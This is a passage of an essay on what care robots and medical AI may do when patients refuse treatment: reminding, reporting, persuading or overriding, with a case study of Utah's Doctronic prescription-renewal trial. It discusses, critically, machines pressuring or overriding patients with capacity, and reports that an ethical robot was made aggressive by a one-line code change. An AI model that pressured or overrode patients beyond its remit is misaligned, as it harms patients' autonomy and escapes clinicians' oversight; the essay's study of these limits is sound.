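The answer also depends on where we draw the boundaries of the domain. "Responding to refusals" is partly agreed and partly disputed. If we divide it into overriding a refusal and persisting after one, overriding looks settled, at least for patients with capacity. We could divide persisting further, and might find that nearly everyone would correct a simple misunderstanding. Finer boundaries are often sensible because they separate the easy decisions from the hard ones, but a company could also draw them so that its product falls just inside the agreed part.

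Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also replied to the critics, doubts that it is wise to make real-world use of machines that reason about ethics. If they became practical, he would want a public consultation before they were used, and stricter oversight than for ordinary robots afterwards. A consultation would at least let patients and nurses dispute a claim that everyone agrees, and it might reveal that they object to something the ethicists hadn't considered.

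### Predicting what people would think on reflection

Researchers could try to predict what people would think if they judged better, instead of looking for agreement that already exists. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg start with a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and told that a kidney had become available. He had a few minutes to decide which patient would get it, but he was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

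Ethics committees have more time, but they often meet too briefly to hear everyone, and experts' values can differ from those of the community that pays for the hospital. Ignorance and bias also affect the public's judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want to model what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They would run surveys and experiments to find out which features of a case people consider relevant, then use machine learning to predict judgements free of the usual errors.

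They borrow the idea from Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who claimed that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They report that a 1976 study confirmed this. Ignorance is the easiest error to test for, because researchers can give people the facts and ask again. It is harder to check a prediction of what someone would think without a bias he has always had.

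The method suits the surgeon's problem, because he has to choose someone and could compare his choice with the model's. It is less suited to deciding what a machine may do by itself. In a contested domain, an accurate model of people's better judgement would be as divided as they are. The model could show that some disputes come only from ignorance, which would be very useful, but for the rest the programmer would have to side with the larger group, as Awad and colleagues did.

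It is also unclear whose considered judgement a machine should model when a patient refuses treatment. Most people might, on reflection, want a nurse to try again with the man who refuses the antibiotic, but he might not. Adam Poulsen, the lead author of the replies, would let a care robot adapt to the values of the person it looks after, within fixed safety limits, almost as if that person had programmed it. A patient could then say, while he is well, how often he wants the robot to ask and whom it may tell, though these instructions are useful only as long as he can change them. Erica Neely, another contributor, argues similarly that someone who agrees to have a health care robot has accepted some paternalism in advance, so the robot should probably refuse him the fourth glass of wine. But she adds that patients may withdraw from treatment, and that in palliative care the wine may do more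 good than harm.

### Acting on clear cases and passing on the rest

The other option is to sort individual cases. The machine acts when a case closely resembles those on which people agree, and passes all other cases to a person. This is roughly the Andersons' narrower rule, and they too recommend keeping humans involved where people don't agree on the ethics.

The machine must recognise disputed cases, which is difficult. The Andersons' programs learn a rule general enough to give provisional answers to cases nobody has judged, so an answer doesn't show that ethicists agree on that case. Awad and colleagues' version allows for ties. If the rule has clauses favouring each of two actions, neither is preferable, and the machine may do either. A cautious designer could have it call a person instead. But a rule learned from majorities can give a clear answer even when people are split 51 to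 49, so ties would identify only some of the disputes. It would be better to store how divided people were about each training case, and to pass any new case that resembles a divided one to a person.

Passing a case on also takes time. Ben Byford, the paper's second author, cites research on driverless cars suggesting that expecting passengers to stay alert enough to take over may be too optimistic. A missed tablet usually leaves hours rather than seconds to respond, so a handover is much more realistic at a bedside than on a motorway. It still fails if the doctor has forty messages waiting and opens none before the evening.

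### Reminding, reporting, persuading and overriding

Agreement is only one of the things that matter in deciding what a machine may do about a patient's treatment. It also matters whether the machine can get the information it needs, whether someone can undo its mistakes, and who is responsible for them.

| Task | Do people agree? | What the machine must know | If it makes a mistake | Who answers for it |
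|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Apparently, for the most part | The time, the dose, whether he has taken it | Usually only a nuisance, but a repeated dose can harm him | Whoever set the schedule, or the manufacturer |
| Reporting a refusal | More when serious harm is likely | That he refused, and what a missed dose could do | The clinician can't forget what she has heard, but can still leave him alone | The clinician, once she has the report |
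| Persuading | Little evidence, and some sign of division | Why he refuses, who has already tried, how distressed he is | He can refuse again, unless he has already had the treatment | Unclear |
| Overriding | Ethicists do, that staff may not if he has capacity | Whether he has capacity | Often nobody can undo it | The staff who order or carry out the treatment |

Reminding seems the safest of the four, and its main danger is that it turns into persuading. A second reminder is harmless if the patient slept through the first, but if he has already said no, it is an attempt to change his mind. A robot therefore needs to tell whether the patient didn't hear the reminder or refused, and to stop reminding him if he refused.

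Reporting is harder to judge. The focus groups largely agreed that a robot should call for help if a man couldn't get up, but Hooker and Kim seem to differ from the Andersons about whether it should report a refusal when little is at stake. A doctor can enter in advance how dangerous a missed dose is, so the robot doesn't have to assess the patient's state of mind. But a busy doctor who reads only "Refused 8 p.m. tablet" may assume the patient is confused. If the robot also passes on what he said, she is more likely to notice that he has a reason. A patient who objects to any report loses some privacy even if the doctor does nothing, so it is worth getting his instructions beforehand.

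Most of the arguments against delegating apply to persuading a patient. There is little evidence that people agree on when to try again, and the machine would have to make judgements that nurses find difficult. The Andersons would hold the designers responsible, but a designer who never met the patient can hardly judge whether a fourth conversation wore him down. A manager could be responsible for setting a limit on attempts, and within it a machine could reasonably do some smaller tasks, such as answering a question about side effects or asking whether the patient would like to see a nurse. Answering his question doesn't require the machine to decide that he needs to hear something again.

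Ethicists agree more about overriding a patient than about any of the other three, yet it is the one a machine should be least free to do. Agreement isn't always a reason to delegate, and here the agreement is that staff may not override a patient who has capacity. A hospital can follow that rule by using a robot that has no means of giving an injection, and such a robot doesn't need to assess capacity. Removing the means is also safer than programming a prohibition. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code.

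Because feeding is its job, Fossa's feeding robot must also detect that the patient has refused, stop, and call someone. If she lacks capacity, a nurse may lawfully resume feeding her in her best interests, and the robot's mistake will only have delayed her meal. A robot that wrongly kept going would have force-fed a woman who had the capacity to refuse.

A machine may sometimes take control from a person. Poulsen describes a wheelchair that lets its user drive but locks him out of the controls when he is about to hit something. The sensors only have to measure distance, the user gets the controls back, and a collision could hurt someone else. It would be hard to find a refused medical treatment with all three features.

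### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the US state of Utah announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), it is the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

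The system handles what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals". According to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, it evaluates the patient's answers and renews an existing prescription without a clinician involved at the time, but may not start a new one. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* adds that renewals last 30 to 90 days, exclude controlled substances, and go to a clinician if the system detects a clinical concern. The system therefore comes close to acting on clear cases and referring the rest to a clinician.

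Doctronic offers agreement as evidence that its system works, claiming that it matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure is less informative about renewals than it sounds, because if doctors would renew 99 of every 100 routine prescriptions, a program that renewed all of them would also score 99%, with a kappa of zero. The state would learn more from how often the system stops when a doctor would have stopped.

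Whether the program can do so depends on what it knows about the patient. In May 2026, four months after the announcement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider for the trial. It compared this with the information that clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because a doctor in a hurry may not read the record either. But a doctor who has met the patient may remember something the patient leaves out of his answers, which a program that has only those answers has no way of knowing.

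Mistakes are partly reversible, because a wrong renewal lapses after at most 90 days, though a drug can do harm well before then. A company can also be held responsible. Utah's agreements under this programme can include restitution to users, time to correct a breach, and fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The state had earlier made such agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help in diagnosing certain dental conditions. Assisting a diagnosis resembles what Corti does. An app that talks to a distressed teenager could easily come much closer to persuading him, for instance if he refuses to tell an adult what is wrong.

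Utah let the Doctronic system renew prescriptions without waiting for doctors to agree. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic agreement. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the trial was still running in May. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, had told Fierce Healthcare for *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", referring to the limits on what different people in medicine may do. A doctor can agree with every renewal the system issues and still object to a commerce department deciding who may issue them. The Andersons' rule covers only whether ethicists agree on the right action, so it doesn't address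 that objection.

The trial also largely avoids the question of refusals. The system approves requests for renewal, so a patient who has decided to stop his medicine presumably doesn't make one, leaving no refusal for the system to accept or challenge. This spares him any nagging, but it could also mean that nobody notices he has stopped. The Andersons' robot would notify his doctor if stopping could harm him. A renewal service could also message the doctor when a patient lets a prescription lapse, but it would then need a way to tell whether he had decided to stop or had forgotten.
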